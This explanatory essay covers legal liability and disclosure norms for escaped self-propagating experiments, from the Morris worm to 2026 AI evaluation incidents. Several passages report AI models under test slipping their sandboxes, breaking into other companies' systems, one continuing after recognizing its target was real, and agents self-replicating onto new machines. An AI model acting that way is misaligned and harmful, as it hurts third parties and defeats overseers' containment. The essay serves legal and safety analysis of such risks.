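# Legal liability and disclosure norms for researchers whose self-propagating experiments escape

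## Worms, capability tests and the legal terms needed to follow the cases

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person starting each copy. Researchers have written programs that move or copy themselves across networks since the early 1970s, mostly to find out what such programs can do. Occasionally one of these experiments escapes, meaning it runs on systems the researchers did not intend it to reach, or on far more systems than they planned. After Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm in 1988, US courts had to decide what a researcher owes, and to whom, when an experiment spreads to machines whose owners never agreed to it. The same question arose again in 2026, when AI models under test at several companies broke into the systems of other organizations.

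A researcher whose experiment escapes may face a fine or prison term, or may have to compensate the people whose machines stopped working, obey a court order, or promptly report what happened. Some people would also require institutional review, in which people who are not conducting a risky experiment must approve it before it runs. Much depends on how the program escaped and what its author knew at the time.

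### How a worm spreads

A worm repeats four steps. A copy on one machine searches for another it can reach, often by trying random network addresses. It gets in, usually through a software flaw or a weak password, then transfers its own code and starts it. The new copy then begins searching too. A virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to files and spreads when people share them. A 1994 law review note, *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?*, criticized the use of "virus" for every kind of malicious program.

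Since every copy makes more copies, the count doubles at a roughly steady pace while fresh targets last. Starting from one machine, with a doubling time T, there are 2^(t/T) infected machines after time t. Ten doublings make 1,024 and sixteen make 65,536. For real values of T, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a worm that infected at least 75,000 machines in January 2003 and at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Unchecked doubling at that speed would take one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. Code Red, a worm of 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and would have needed ten hours. (Slammer actually took about ten minutes to reach 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, because its own traffic clogged the networks and because random guessing finds fewer new victims as they run out.)

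Suppose an author expects a worm to double every hour, but it doubles every half hour. After eight hours there are 65,536 copies instead of the expected 256, so a twofold error in speed has produced a 256-fold error in size. Delay is just as harmful. Network operators responded quickly to Slammer and began filtering out its traffic within the hour, but by then the worm had long since infected nearly every machine it could.

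Moore and colleagues report two further findings that matter to anyone who thinks an experiment is safe because it is harmless by design. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to canceled flights and failed cash machines. Two programming errors in the code that picked addresses also meant that any one copy could reach only part of the internet, but the copies started from different points and together covered all of it.

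### The worms at Xerox PARC

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), borrowed it for programs meant to do useful work. Their paper, *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), describes a building with more than a hundred Alto computers on one network, most of them idle at night. Each worm had a set number of segments, one to a machine. A segment queried one address after another until an idle machine answered, then asked that machine to restart and load the worm over the network. Nobody could force an Alto to restart from outside, so the machine had to accept the request, and the worm did not break in. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to disks, so they could promise their colleagues that files were safe. They wrote that the scheme depended on users' cooperation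 and confidence in the programmers.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. They suspected that one copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed as soon as it started. The worm was designed to maintain its number of segments, so after each crash it tried the next idle machine and crashed that one too. Restarting a machine only made it available to the worm again, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Out of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern", Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special message that made every running worm quit. The message stopped the worm, but about a hundred computers around the building had crashed.

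They later worked out other ways for a worm to grow by mistake. If someone unplugs a link in the middle of the network and separates the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement. When the link is restored, there are two worms. So they wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or shut down any worm that passed a size limit. After that the worms stayed under control, one of them for more than a month.

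The harm was limited to a morning of disrupted work, on machines that belonged to the authors' employer and whose users knew about the experiments. It is hard to see who could have sued. But the mistake was an ordinary one. A copy of the program was faulty, and a rule made the worm respond to failure by growing. The stop message worked partly because all the worms were on one network that the authors could reach, which an author cannot count on once a worm has spread to other people's networks.

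### What evaluators ask AI models to do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluations relevant here test hacking and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and runs there without human help. The developer is the company that builds the model. The evaluator runs the test and may work for the developer or for an outside organization. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical hacking test, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Software around the model lets it run commands, which makes it an agent rather than just a chatbot. The test runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the program being tested from other systems.

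*Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* (LMAs are language-model agents), an early report from the Alignment Research Center, argued that the danger depends on how a system behaves in real surroundings, while most benchmarks measure short, self-contained problems. Evaluators have therefore made their sandboxes increasingly resemble real networks, even though written tests would be safer.

Evaluators also remove safeguards. A publicly released model comes with monitoring, filters that block dangerous requests, and training to refuse them. Testing with all of these in place shows how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Anthropic switches off the filters and monitoring in such tests and sometimes also uses versions without the refusal training. OpenAI (2026) said it tested without its usual filters to estimate maximal ability. According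 to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers has its signatories give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. The practice seems reasonable, but it leaves the sandbox as nearly the only protection for everyone else, and Anthropic concedes that it is safe only if the containment holds.

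A replication test requires more than fetching a flag. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), on other machines without human supervision. In a May 2026 study, the US group Palisade Research set up computers with deliberately planted flaws. The agent had to find the flaw, break in, take login details, transfer a model's files and start a working copy there, which could then attack the next machine. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported success in 81 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both installed copies of Alibaba's openly available Qwen model because their own weights are not public. A small Qwen model copying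 itself also succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. A year earlier the best rate had been 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

In one run, after a single prompt, that small model spread to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. It is a new kind of worm because it found a different flaw on each machine, whereas Slammer exploited a single flaw and could be stopped with one patch. But Slammer was 376 bytes long and ran on any vulnerable server, while each copy of the Qwen model needs a high-end graphics processor. The flaws the Qwen agent exploited were also planted, on machines without security monitoring.

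Palisade Research told its models to spread. Other tests look at whether an agent will copy itself without being told to, for instance while it balances the load on a group of servers, or when an automated process keeps shutting down its copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) ran such tests in an isolated environment and found that models equally able to replicate could differ greatly in how risky their behavior was. Whether a person ordered the copying may matter a good deal to a court.

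### Three kinds of escape

Some authors deliberately release a program onto a network of other people's computers and misjudge how far it will spread. Morris's worm is the standard example. Such an author has chosen to enter strangers' computers and can claim a mistake only about the scale.

An accidental leak is different because the author meant to contain the program and believed it was contained, but someone had left a connection open. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner meant that they did.

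In the newest kind of escape, the agent gets through an existing barrier by its own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models under test circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and went on to compromise another company's systems. No person picked the target or the method. Someone who writes an ordinary worm has written down how it gets in and could in principle work out beforehand what the code would do, whereas an evaluator has no such text to read.

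Real cases do not always fit one category. Anthropic's models got out through access that was already open, which makes the incident a leak. But they then attacked real companies that no human had selected, and one model continued after recognizing that its target was real.

### Fault, permission and court orders

An escape can be both a crime and a civil wrong. A crime is an offense against the public. A prosecutor brings the case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and asks for punishment. A civil wrong is an injury to a particular party. That party sues, usually for money (damages), and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

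Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. American lawyers commonly rank mental states in four levels taken from the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962. Suppose an evaluator's test agent breaks into a stranger's server. The evaluator acts with purpose, or intent in the narrow sense, if getting into that server is her aim. She acts with knowledge if she doesn't want to get in but is practically certain that the agent will. She is reckless if, in the code's words, she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" (American Law Institute, 2021) and doing so grossly deviates from accepted standards. Running the test after a warning about a hole in the sandbox might qualify. She is negligent if she should have noticed the risk but didn't. In a 2021 Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the difference between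 purpose and knowledge with two drivers, one who steers at a neighbor he hates and another who is fleeing a crime and would prefer an empty road, but sees a pedestrian and drives on.

None of the four levels depends on motive. In *Mens Rea*, a report for the US Congress, Foster (2021) quotes a federal appeals court: "A defendant can be guilty even if he has the best of motives." This is a problem for researchers, because their first defense is generally that they were doing research. An experiment's purpose can still matter in sentencing or as evidence of what the researcher expected, but it does not by itself cancel an intent to enter someone's computer. A statute may also require intent for one part of an offense and a less culpable mental state, or none, for another. Foster writes that courts have persistent difficulty deciding which mental state applies to which part. Negligence is the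 usual ground for liability in civil cases but is seldom enough for a federal crime.

Strict liability means liability without proof of any of these mental states. In criminal law, it applies mostly to regulatory offenses. If a federal criminal statute does not specify a mental state, courts ordinarily presume that Congress intended to require some guilty knowledge. In civil law, strict liability covers certain unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

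Authorization is permission to use a computer, given by its owner or someone else entitled to give it. The concept is central to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. The worm programmers at PARC had authorization. An evaluator has it for her own sandbox, and a contract may extend it to a partner's test network, but telling a model in a prompt that everything it can reach is part of the exercise does not authorize the use of a stranger's computer.

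An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can punish anyone who disobeys. An owner whose machines are still under attack may want an injunction more urgently than money.

### Disclosing a flaw and disclosing an incident

Security researchers have an established practice for reporting flaws in other people's products, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Many companies encourage this with a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action if the finder keeps to stated conditions. These conditions usually require good-faith security research, which means testing to find or fix a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm.

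Incident disclosure means telling victims, authorities or the public that an experiment reached systems it should not have reached. OpenAI had to make both vulnerability and incident disclosures in July 2026. It reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of the software its models had broken through, and it notified the owners of services where the models had used other people's accounts. Keeping a flaw quiet until it is fixed protects users, but victims who don't know about a break-in can't change their stolen passwords. An incident report also describes the researcher's own conduct and may end up in front of a judge. The researcher may be the only person who knows about the break-in. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach that month had not noticed the intrusions.

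## The Morris worm: release, conviction and appeal

In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. He knew of several security flaws in Unix, then the most common operating system on the internet, and in October he began writing a worm to exploit them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), said his goal was to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was.

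### A worm meant to go unnoticed

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He meant it to use very little computing time, and he made it hard to detect and to read so that other programmers could not easily kill it. The worm got into machines through a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, and a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. It also guessed passwords.

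The code had no instructions to damage anything. Spafford pointed out in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991, first presented in 1989) that it also had no way to stop the spread. The PARC worms had an emergency stop, but Morris relied on computers being switched off, which would kill the copy running on them and happened to most machines every week or two.

Morris did some testing before the release. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that Cornell's mail logs show trials of one of the attacks from October 19 onward. On the evening of November 2, Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

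### Why the limit on copies failed

Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. Morris therefore programmed each arriving copy to check whether the machine already had a copy, and to install itself if the answer was no. An administrator could protect a machine by programming it to answer yes falsely, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway on every seventh yes.

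Under that rule, a machine that gets *n* visits after its first infection ends up with about *n*/7 extra copies. The limit works only if *n* stays small between restarts, and Morris badly underestimated *n*. Spafford's chronology mentions a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged over 225 infection attempts in one night from Cornell computers alone. On an infected machine, that many visits would have meant about 32 extra copies. Each extra copy also tried to infect other machines, which raised *n* for them.

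Spafford describes the rule a little differently from the court. In his account, one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. But the rule was only part of the problem, because Eichin and Rochlis read the code and found that the check itself often failed. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could miss one another, and on a slow machine the exchange between two copies timed out, so both kept running. Even when the check worked, the copy chosen to quit kept attacking other accounts for a while first. The more overloaded a machine became, the less likely the check was to work. Within about an hour, one machine at the University of Utah had 100 processes waiting to run, when fewer than ten would have been normal at night.

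Doug McIlroy, a character witness for Morris, doubted that a trial on an isolated network would have caught the error. In a 2017 message to the Unix history mailing list TUHS, he wrote that such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, because everything would go quiet once every machine had a copy. He added, half in jest, that Cornell should have punished Morris for his "lack of appreciation of exponentials". McIlroy's point about testing seems right for a small network, since each copy crossed off the machines it had already infected and cleared that list only after twelve hours. The error depended on the size of the network, and no test network as large as the internet was available.

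### The warning

Morris soon saw that the worm was reinfecting machines far faster than he had expected and called Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth anonymously warned a mailing list for network specialists that "there may be a virus loose on the internet" and gave three steps for stopping the spread.

The advice was good. One step dealt with the flaw in the user-lookup program, which nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. A programmer at Berkeley did so at about eight in the morning, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. Berkeley sent out a repair that evening, almost sixteen hours after Sudduth's posting.

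Hardly anyone saw the warning in time. It traveled by e-mail over the network that the worm was clogging, and many sites had shut off their mail because the worm was arriving that way. Eichin and Rochlis say that the message took twenty hours to get past one relay computer and six more to reach MIT. But according to the time stamps they reproduce, it arrived at 5:59 on Saturday morning, more than two days after Sudduth sent it. By then most sites had removed the worm.

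Sudduth later said he had stayed anonymous because he "didn't want to answer questions about how I knew". That is understandable, but it made the warning less useful. An earlier alarm that night had included a telephone number at Berkeley, and people at MIT eventually reached the Berkeley team by phone. A call from Morris would probably have done more good than the posting, but it would also have identified him. A week after the release, Ostrow and Maugh reported in *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* a Justice Department attorney's view that steps to halt the spread would make criminal intent harder to prove. In the end, the courts did not require proof of the kind of intent that such steps could have disproved.

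### How many machines, and at what cost

Nobody counted the computers the worm infected. The usual estimate of 6,000 apparently came from applying one MIT estimate, that a tenth of the machines there had the worm, to the whole internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. This account is from *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. But not all sites had the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 computers were infected. Spafford put the proportion at under 5 percent, which is fewer than 3,000 computers.

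The cost estimates are even less precise. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end looks too low, since two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, together reported $172,500. The Second Circuit gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Some in the industry cited $96 million. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* reports that Cornell's investigators disputed that figure because nobody had permanently lost any work or data. Nearly all of the cost was staff time and lost computing time.

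The uncertainty hardly mattered in the criminal case, because the felony required a total loss of at least $1,000 within a year, and Livermore's estimate alone was a hundred times that.

### Cornell's own inquiry

Cornell's provost appointed a commission of professors and administrators to investigate. Two missing interviews seriously limited its work: Morris declined to speak on his lawyer's advice, and the commission could not reach a Harvard friend to whom he had reportedly spoken several times around the release. It worked from computer files, telephone records and interviews with other people. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarized the result for the university's newspaper.

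The commission found that Morris had acted alone. It thought he probably wanted the worm to spread undetected and did not want to clog anyone's computer. But it said he should have known that the worm would replicate uncontrollably, and that his failure to consider the likely consequences amounted to "reckless disregard" of them. It also found that once the worm was loose, he made only "minimal efforts" to stop it and told nobody in a position of responsibility.

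The commission also rejected the defense that the worm had served the public by exposing weak security. Specialists already knew that Unix had many flaws, and the commission considered the publicity an accidental by-product. "Society does not condone burglary on the grounds that it heightens concern about safety ..." it wrote. It never established a motive, and suggested that Morris may simply have been absorbed in his creation without any definite purpose. The appeals judges, however, concluded that he had meant to demonstrate weak security. Spafford was puzzled that so many people claimed to know Morris's intentions before he had said anything in public.

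Press accounts conflict on whether the commission faulted Morris for not reporting the flaws he had found. The Harvard Crimson reported that the commission thought he should have told someone, but Meredith quotes the passage at greater length: "It is hard to fault him for not reporting flaws that he discovered." The direct quotation is the better evidence, and it indicates that the commission excused his silence about the flaws. Universities and software vendors disagreed at the time about whether reporting a flaw helped or merely advertised it, and Morris's teachers and fellow students had given him no clear guidance. The commission did blame him for releasing the worm and for keeping quiet once it was out.

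Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year. The commission had the impression that computer scientists wanted him disciplined but did not want his career ruined, though it admitted that it had not polled them systematically.

### Trial and sentence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was an uncertain basis for a prosecution. GAO warned in June 1989 that nobody had yet tried it on a case of this kind and that it left some terms undefined. A grand jury indicted Morris the following month on a single felony count. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, noted that the Justice Department had taken more than eight months to secure the indictment. McIlroy recalled that the judge, Howard Munson, pressed the prosecutor to reduce the charge to a misdemeanor and accepted the felony charge only after senior department officials backed it.

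Morris testified at trial that the worm was an experiment and that his own programming error had sent it out of control. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* reports that the prosecutor called it a "full-scale assault". The jury convicted Morris in January 1990.

Morris faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. On May 4 Munson sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, and ordered him to pay the costs of his supervision. An Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990) says that prosecutors had asked for the maximum. But Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the hearing, wrote in Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990) that the prosecutor spoke only briefly and hoped for some jail time.

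Most of the argument in court was about the federal sentencing guidelines. A report prepared for the judge classed the offense as fraud and deceit, raised the score because of Morris's special skills, and arrived at a sentence of just under two years. Kestenbaum thought the figure was 21 months. The defense replied that Morris had deceived nobody for gain and that the closest category was destruction of property, which carried a shorter sentence. Munson decided that none of the guidelines fit, so he was free to choose the sentence. "The characteristics of this case were not fraud and deceit," he said, according to a New York Times quotation in Business Insider's *How The 'Computer Wizard' Who Created The First Internet Virus Got Off*.

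Those who wanted a prison term mostly worried about future worms. Kenneth Rosenblatt, a California prosecutor who specialized in technology crimes, told The Times that even a prank gone wrong was serious enough to require jail. Spafford had warned before the trial that excusing vandals because they said they meant no damage would encourage others. At the other extreme, some wanted to reward Morris and punish the vendors and operators for sloppy security. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house out of metal.

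Morris's lawyers argued for leniency by calling him "too decent a kid" for jail and saying that he had taken responsibility. Kestenbaum found the sentence unsurprising because a judge looks mainly at what a defendant is likely to do next. It was hard to imagine Morris releasing another worm, and he never released one. Spafford himself later said that a misdemeanor charge might have been better and that Morris should be considered for a pardon, according to Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now*. Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, also came to favor a pardon.

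### Did he have to intend the damage?

Morris appealed on two points. The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. (Federal interest computers included the government's own machines and certain others.) Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. If so, the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers, and much of the worm's design suggested that he didn't.

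The government first argued that the comma after "authorization" separated "intentionally" from everything that followed. The Second Circuit was not convinced, because courts had sometimes applied such adverbs to later phrases whatever the punctuation, as the Supreme Court had done with a food stamp law. The judges therefore turned to the statute's history.

The statute's drafting history helped the government more. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and used that word only once, before the access. A Senate committee explained that it wanted the stricter word to avoid punishing "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as that of a person who stumbles into someone else's files. Because the committee was concerned with how people got in, the judges concluded that "intentionally"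 applied to the access rather than the damage.

Morris had two reasonable replies. First, the same Senate report described the new offense as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. Second, he argued that other parts of the statute state a mental state twice because they require a different one for each step. The court found that explanation plausible but said it could not account for the 1984 text, which had repeated the same word. Congress evidently knew how to require a mental state for the damage, and it dropped that requirement in 1986.

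The court discussed the committee reports more briefly. It called them "isolated language" that arguably supported Morris and held that the provision's wording, structure and purpose outweighed them. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because both committees were describing this very offense and a drafter might drop a repeated adverb as redundant. Still, the change from two adverbs to one is in the law Congress passed, which is a reasonable ground for giving it more weight than the reports.

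The court did not replace intent with a lesser mental state, such as recklessness or negligence about the damage. If the statute had required intent to cause damage, the Cornell commission's view that Morris probably did not want to clog computers would have helped him considerably, but a requirement of recklessness might not have saved him.

### Was he "without authorization"?

Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which entitled him to send mail to other computers on the network and look up their users. The provision punished only access without authorization, and he argued that at worst he had exceeded authorized access, meaning that he had permission to use the system but went beyond what it allowed.

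The Second Circuit reasoned that Morris did not use the mail program or the lookup program "in any way related to their intended function". He sent no mail and looked nobody up, but used holes in both programs to get into computers by a route that their owners had not offered. Permission to use a public service therefore does not include permission to run one's own code on the machine through it.

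The test is hard to apply to the mail program because it is unclear whether the programmer's intention counts or the computer owner's. The hole was a debugging option that a programmer had put there deliberately, and according to Eichin and Rochlis it was switched on by default in widely used versions, but an owner might never have known about it. The judges admitted that some uses of these programs might fall in a "nebulous area" but thought that Morris was well outside it. They also had a stronger argument, which was that he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account and to guess other people's passwords. Neither was merely an overuse of a permission he already had.

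Morris also argued that Congress had aimed the provision at "outsiders" with no right to use any federal interest computer. The court agreed that outsiders were the main target but did not exempt everyone else. According to the Senate report, a Labor Department employee could be prosecuted for using the department's computers to break into the FBI's. Morris had also conceded that his conduct was covered by a neighboring provision, which made trespass on government computers a misdemeanor. That provision also required access without authorization, so the concession weakened his main argument.

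The trial judge did not define "authorization" for the jury, and the Second Circuit approved because it considered the word ordinary. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Spafford (1994) noted in a message to a security mailing list.

### What the precedent covers

Under *Morris*, the felony as worded in 1986 required intentional access without permission, but not intent to cause damage or loss. The access still had to cause damage or loss of use, and at least $1,000 in losses, so PC Gamer's account goes too far in saying that intent to gain unauthorized access is enough even if the intruder does nothing with it. The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, although others may follow it, and Congress has since rewritten the provision.

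Morris did not pick the individual machines, which the worm found by itself, but this made no difference. He had built the worm to enter strangers' computers, and on appeal he did not deny that he intended it to do so.

In *Morris*, the Second Circuit did not decide whether someone who intended no access at all would be liable, because it had no such defendant before it. Suppose a researcher runs a worm on a laboratory network that she believes is closed, but a cable she doesn't know about connects it to the internet. The Senate report that the court relied on would help her, since Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude careless access. Her position would be weaker if she had seen the cable and started the worm anyway, practically certain that it would get out. The court did not decide whether that certainty counts as intent.

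## Worms released as pranks, studies or repairs, and what happened to their authors

After Morris's conviction, people continued to release worms onto other people's machines and give harmless reasons for it. Some said they were curious or bored, one wanted to measure the internet, and others meant to repair the machines their worms entered. The consequences for them depended less on their reasons than on whether the police could find them and whether the country had a law that applied.

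### Two pranks

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar, then 19, released a worm on the social network MySpace. It used cross-site scripting, a technique for planting code in a web page so that it runs in the browser of anyone who views the page. When a MySpace member viewed an infected profile, the worm copied itself to that member's profile. Kamkar pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to a felony under section 502(c)(8) of the California Penal Code, which covers knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant" such as a worm. He received three years' probation and 90 days of community service, and could use a computer only for work. He also had to pay MySpace restitution, and SC Media's *MySpace superworm creator sentenced to probation, community service* describes the amount as undisclosed.

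These details come from MySpace, the victim, which had helped with the prosecution, according to TechSpot's *MySpace speaks about Samy Kamkar's sentencing*. Kamkar pleaded guilty, so no trial tested whether it mattered that the worm was a prank.

Ashley Towns, a 21-year-old Australian programmer, released the first iPhone worm, ikee, in November 2009. It replaced the owner's wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. It spread only among phones whose owners had "jailbroken" them (removed Apple's restrictions), installed a remote-login program and kept its default password. Towns told reporters he had acted out of "curiosity and boredom", according to Computerworld. Cult of Mac's *iPhone Worm Creator Snags App Dev Job* quotes him calling ikee an "experiment that got out of hand", and adds that he said he wanted to raise the issue of security. All three explanations may be true, but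 they show that a court can learn little from an author's stated purpose alone. Towns also said that he had infected the first 100 phones himself, so the release was deliberate.

The worm did little harm, but Graham Cluley, a consultant at the security company Sophos, pointed out in *Worm author tells media he initially infected 100 iPhones* that every owner of an infected phone had to repair it and pay for the data the worm used while searching for new targets. Chris Gatford, who ran tests for the security firm HackLabs, thought the authorities should leave Towns alone because ikee did not seem malicious and could not spread much further. The Australian Federal Police and the phone company Optus would not tell Computerworld whether they planned to act, though Optus said the worm affected only customers who had tampered with their phones.

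Within weeks an app company hired Towns, and Cult of Mac reported that he had faced no criminal charges. By then a more malicious iPhone worm, Duh, was trying to steal banking logins. According to iTnews' *Ikee worm author gets developer job*, many people believed that Duh's author had used Towns's worm, ikee, as a template. Someone who releases a working worm cannot control what others make from it, even if the original was harmless.

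### A juvenile in Germany and a missing law in the Philippines

Sven Jaschan's Sasser worm did much more damage than either prank. It appeared on May 1, 2004, and attacked Windows computers. *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (DW, 2005) says it hit up to 18 million, while *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced* (Sayer, 2005) says it crashed hundreds of thousands. Someone who wanted a $250,000 reward from Microsoft informed on Jaschan.

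Jaschan had written Sasser at 17, so the court in Verden tried him as a juvenile, behind closed doors. It found him guilty of three counts of computer sabotage and four of data manipulation, and gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months with three years' probation. An adult could have gone to prison for five years. He also had to do 30 hours of service in a hospital or retirement home, compared with Kamkar's 90 days. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sasser worm author avoids prison*, the judge took Jaschan's age and immediate confession into account, and it was his first offense. He was already working for a security company.

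The ILOVEYOU case never went to trial. The program spread by e-mail from May 4, 2000, and overloaded mail systems around the world. (Recipients had to open an attachment, so it was not strictly a worm.) CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* cites a damage estimate of up to $10 billion. The main suspect, a former computer student in the Philippines named Onel de Guzman, said at the time that he might have released the program by accident, but would not say whether he had written it.

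De Guzman had proposed a thesis on stealing passwords to get free internet time. His professors rejected it as high-tech crime and he dropped out, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (2000). The proposal would have been awkward for him at a trial because it suggested that he had thought about breaking into other people's accounts well before any accidental release, though it did not prove that he released ILOVEYOU deliberately.

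The Philippines had no law on computer crime when the Love Bug spread. After a long search, investigators chose a 1998 law against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, which carried a penalty of up to 20 years. A senior Justice Department official then ruled that the law did not cover computer crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*. The department dismissed the case in August 2000. The country had passed an anti-hacking law by then, but prosecutors could not apply it to earlier conduct, according to Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug charges dropped*.

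The department dropped the love bug charges mainly because of a gap in the law, but it also said the evidence for some of them was insufficient. The National Bureau of Investigation disagreed and asked for the charges to be revived. It argued that prosecutors had ignored the use of the program to break into computer systems, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*.

### A census of the internet by break-in

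In 2012 an anonymous researcher scanned the whole internet using about 420,000 strangers' devices, mostly home routers and television boxes, that accepted empty or default passwords. *Internet Census 2012*, the researcher's paper, estimates that one device testing ten addresses a second should find another open device within an hour. If each new device joined the search, the number would double every hour and reach about 100,000 after 16.5 hours.

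In a trial run that took roughly one night, the scanner spread automatically, starting on each newly found device. The researcher stopped the automatic spread at about thirty thousand devices. After that, a central server tracked open devices and scripts loaded the program onto them. The researcher named this network Carna, and it ran from March to December.

The paper's "Be Nice" section lists precautions that Morris's worm lacked. The program ran at the lowest priority, stopped if something went wrong, and disappeared when the device restarted. It left a text file with an explanation and a contact address. The researcher also avoided rare types of equipment, since these included industrial controls and door security systems, and did not look at traffic passing through the devices. These precautions were sensible, but the devices' owners had not agreed to any of this.

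The researcher also broke the promise not to interfere. During testing, the researcher found a malicious program called Aidra spreading through the same devices. To keep Aidra out, Carna began shutting off each device's remote-login service until the next restart. The researcher wrote in the paper that the "collateral damage" would be far less than the harm from Aidra. That may well be true, but some owners presumably used the service, and the researcher shut it off without their consent.

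The researcher wrote that "no devices were harmed during this experiment". Hardly anyone else could check this claim, because most owners did not know their devices had been used. Mark Schloesser of the security company Rapid7 told SecurityWeek that the method was "highly illegal in most countries". *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) lists the census among studies that the research community has condemned as unethical. The paper criticizes both the break-ins and the release of all the scan data, and notes a continuing dispute about whether other researchers may use the data. The researcher did withhold the program's source code because of the risk of abuse.

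Infosecurity Magazine's *Carna botnet* quotes the same author giving a less scholarly motive, a rare chance to "have fun with computers and the internet" on a huge scale. Nobody has publicly identified the author, so no court has had to decide whether the purpose was scientific or recreational.

### Worms that repaired machines

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, soon entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. It also severely slowed computer systems at Air Canada and several other companies. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reports that in some cases the extra traffic caused nearly as many problems as Blaster.

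The US Navy had even more reason to complain, because Blaster had not infected the internal network it shared with the Marine Corps, so Welchia had nothing to remove there. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble. It was about to install the patch when Welchia arrived and nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). In defence of Welchia's unknown author, the hole was still open, and a malicious worm could have used it that week. Route Fifty concluded that the Navy should patch faster.

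Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited a report on the security mailing list Bugtraq that three quarters of the Navy network was unusable. He wrote that this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

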